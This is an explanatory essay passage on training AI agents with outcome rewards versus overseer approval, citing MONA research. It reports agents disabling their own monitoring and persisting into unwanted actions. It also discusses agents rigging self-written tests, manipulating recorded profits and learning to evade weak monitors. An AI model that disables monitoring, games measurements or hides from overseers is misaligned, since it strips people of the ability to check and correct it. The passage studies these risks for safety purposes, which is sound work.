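OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that often kept trying where earlier ones had stopped. This persistence made the model useful but gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and led the company to pause access. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said in October 2026 that agents' conduct in two further incidents could be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no "satisfying explanation". These accounts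 do not establish that rewards for distant outcomes caused the behaviour.

An agent can persist through poor results without resisting being stopped. B works only if the judge leaves it running for ten weeks, but the agent can still stop whenever the judge tells it to. Developers could therefore test separately whether an agent continues through expected losses and whether it stops at a limit even when continuing would raise its score.

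### Which tasks need long-run rewards?

The choice depends on how easily the agent can influence the final measurement and how well an overseer can judge its steps.

| | Overseer can judge the steps | Overseer cannot judge the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cannot easily influence the result's measurement** | Either method can work | Reward the outcome, as in Go |
| **Agent can influence the result's measurement** | Use approval, as in the loan test | Neither method is reliable |

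Developers can reward the result for computer-checked proofs, as they can in Go, because a correct proof counts however strange its steps look. They can do the same for software if they write thorough tests that the agent cannot change, but the first of the three experiments shows what can go wrong if the agent writes its own tests. Career advice needs approval for a different reason, since its results come too late to train on.

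Developers who can train on either approval or outcomes have to weigh a missed opportunity against possible harm. Suppose an overseer does not understand B, so training on approval produces A, while training on the year's recorded total produces either B or D. D actually loses as much as C, so the break-even point is the same as in the first section's choice between A and an untried strategy. Rewarding the outcome is worthwhile only if the chance of getting D is below about 38%. If D did 10,000 points of damage instead, the chance would have to be below 1%.

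Farquhar and colleagues judged that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They expected MONA to become more valuable as agents grew more capable and developers could no longer rely on finding and correcting hacks. They also warned against training agents on a weak monitor's outputs, because this can teach them to avoid detection.

Running a real business for several years may fall into the last cell of the table. The agent could manipulate the recorded profits, and an overseer may not understand why an early loss is worthwhile. Developers could instead train the agent on a shorter part of the task. People would choose the long-run strategy and decide when to review it, and the agent would earn approval for carrying out each stage. Those people would then face the same problem as a pension fund's committee, because early losses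 could mean either B or C.
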